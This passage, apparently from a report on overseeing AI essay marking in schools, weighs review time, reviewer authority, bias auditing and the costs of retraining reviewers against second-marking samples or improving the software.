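After each change of model, prompt or rubric, the school should run its bank of answers through the tool again and compare the results with the agreed marks. If the pattern of errors has changed, reviewers need a short refresher with new seeded errors. Providers would have to announce updates for this to work. A yearly refresher seems sensible even when nothing has changed, because attention can fade, but no study shows how often reviewers need one.

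### Time, authority and data

Training cannot make up for a lack of time. Suppose a teacher has 120 essays of 600 words to review. Reading one takes about 2.5 minutes at 240 words a minute, choosing a mark with the rubric takes another 1.5, and comparing it with the AI's mark and comments takes 1. That makes 5 minutes per essay, or 10 hours for all 120. If the teacher changes one mark in five and spends 2 minutes each time on the reason and a new comment, the total is nearly 11 hours.

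| Time per essay | What the teacher can do | Time for 120 essays |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | Glance at the mark, at the pace Faas and colleagues set | 30 minutes |
| 2 minutes | Skim the essay | 4 hours |
| About 5.5 minutes | Read, mark first, compare and justify changes | 11 hours |
| 10 minutes | Mark and write feedback without AI | 20 hours |

*Human or AI?* (2025) gave teachers 45 minutes to mark ten student diagrams with a rubric, which is close to the estimate for a full review. Careful review would still save this teacher about nine hours. But a school that bought the tool expecting to save 16 hours has in effect left its teachers only enough time to skim, and a training course will not change that.

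Reviewers also need authority they can use without fear. The EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian system that sent debt notices to welfare recipients. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers' targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A school that rewards fast marking could create the same pressure.

Finally, someone needs data on groups of pupils. Teachers may not be allowed to see sensitive information such as pupils' ethnicity, so an auditor with the right permissions usually handles this data.

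### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

Better software helps every student at once, whereas training has to work for each reviewer and may wear off. Some improvements also take little effort. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave physics essays an average of 66 marks, while AI with the mark scheme gave 54. Showing the AI five sample essays raised its average to 64. The University of Cambridge's *OpRaise Report* found that at some universities the best AI system agreed with human markers about as well as the markers could be expected to agree with each other.

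This is a good argument for fixing known faults before training people to work around them. But a correct average mark does not show that an AI can tell good essays from poor ones, and the physics markers disagreed so much that the study could hardly test this. Good overall agreement can also hide bias against a small group. Finding that bias requires independent marks from people trained to apply the rubric fairly, so improving the system depends on some of the same training.

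Having a second person mark everything is expensive. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports Ofqual's estimates for human marking without AI. Having two people mark every English exam would give the correct grade to about one more pupil in 100. Adding a third marker when the first two disagreed widely would raise this to about four more in 100, but would need at least 2.5 times as many markers. For one business studies question, a second marker made the correct grade slightly less likely.

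Second-marking a random sample is much more practical. Sending 20 teachers on a two-hour course takes 40 hours of their time, plus preparation. In the same 40 hours, colleagues could mark 240 essays at 10 minutes each, without seeing the AI's mark or the first teacher's. If the differences between the two sets of marks have a standard deviation of 2 points out of 20, and two groups each supply half the essays, the sample would measure the gap between the groups' average differences to within about half a point.

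A school with time for only one of these should probably choose the sample, because it measures bias in real marks and corrects some of them, while nobody has shown that training narrows group gaps. But the sample leaves most essays with a single reviewer, so training is the better use of the next 40 hours. Training also tests whether the school can rely on review. If a team with enough time still misses most of the seeded errors, the school should stop using the tool for marks that count, or pay for more independent marking.
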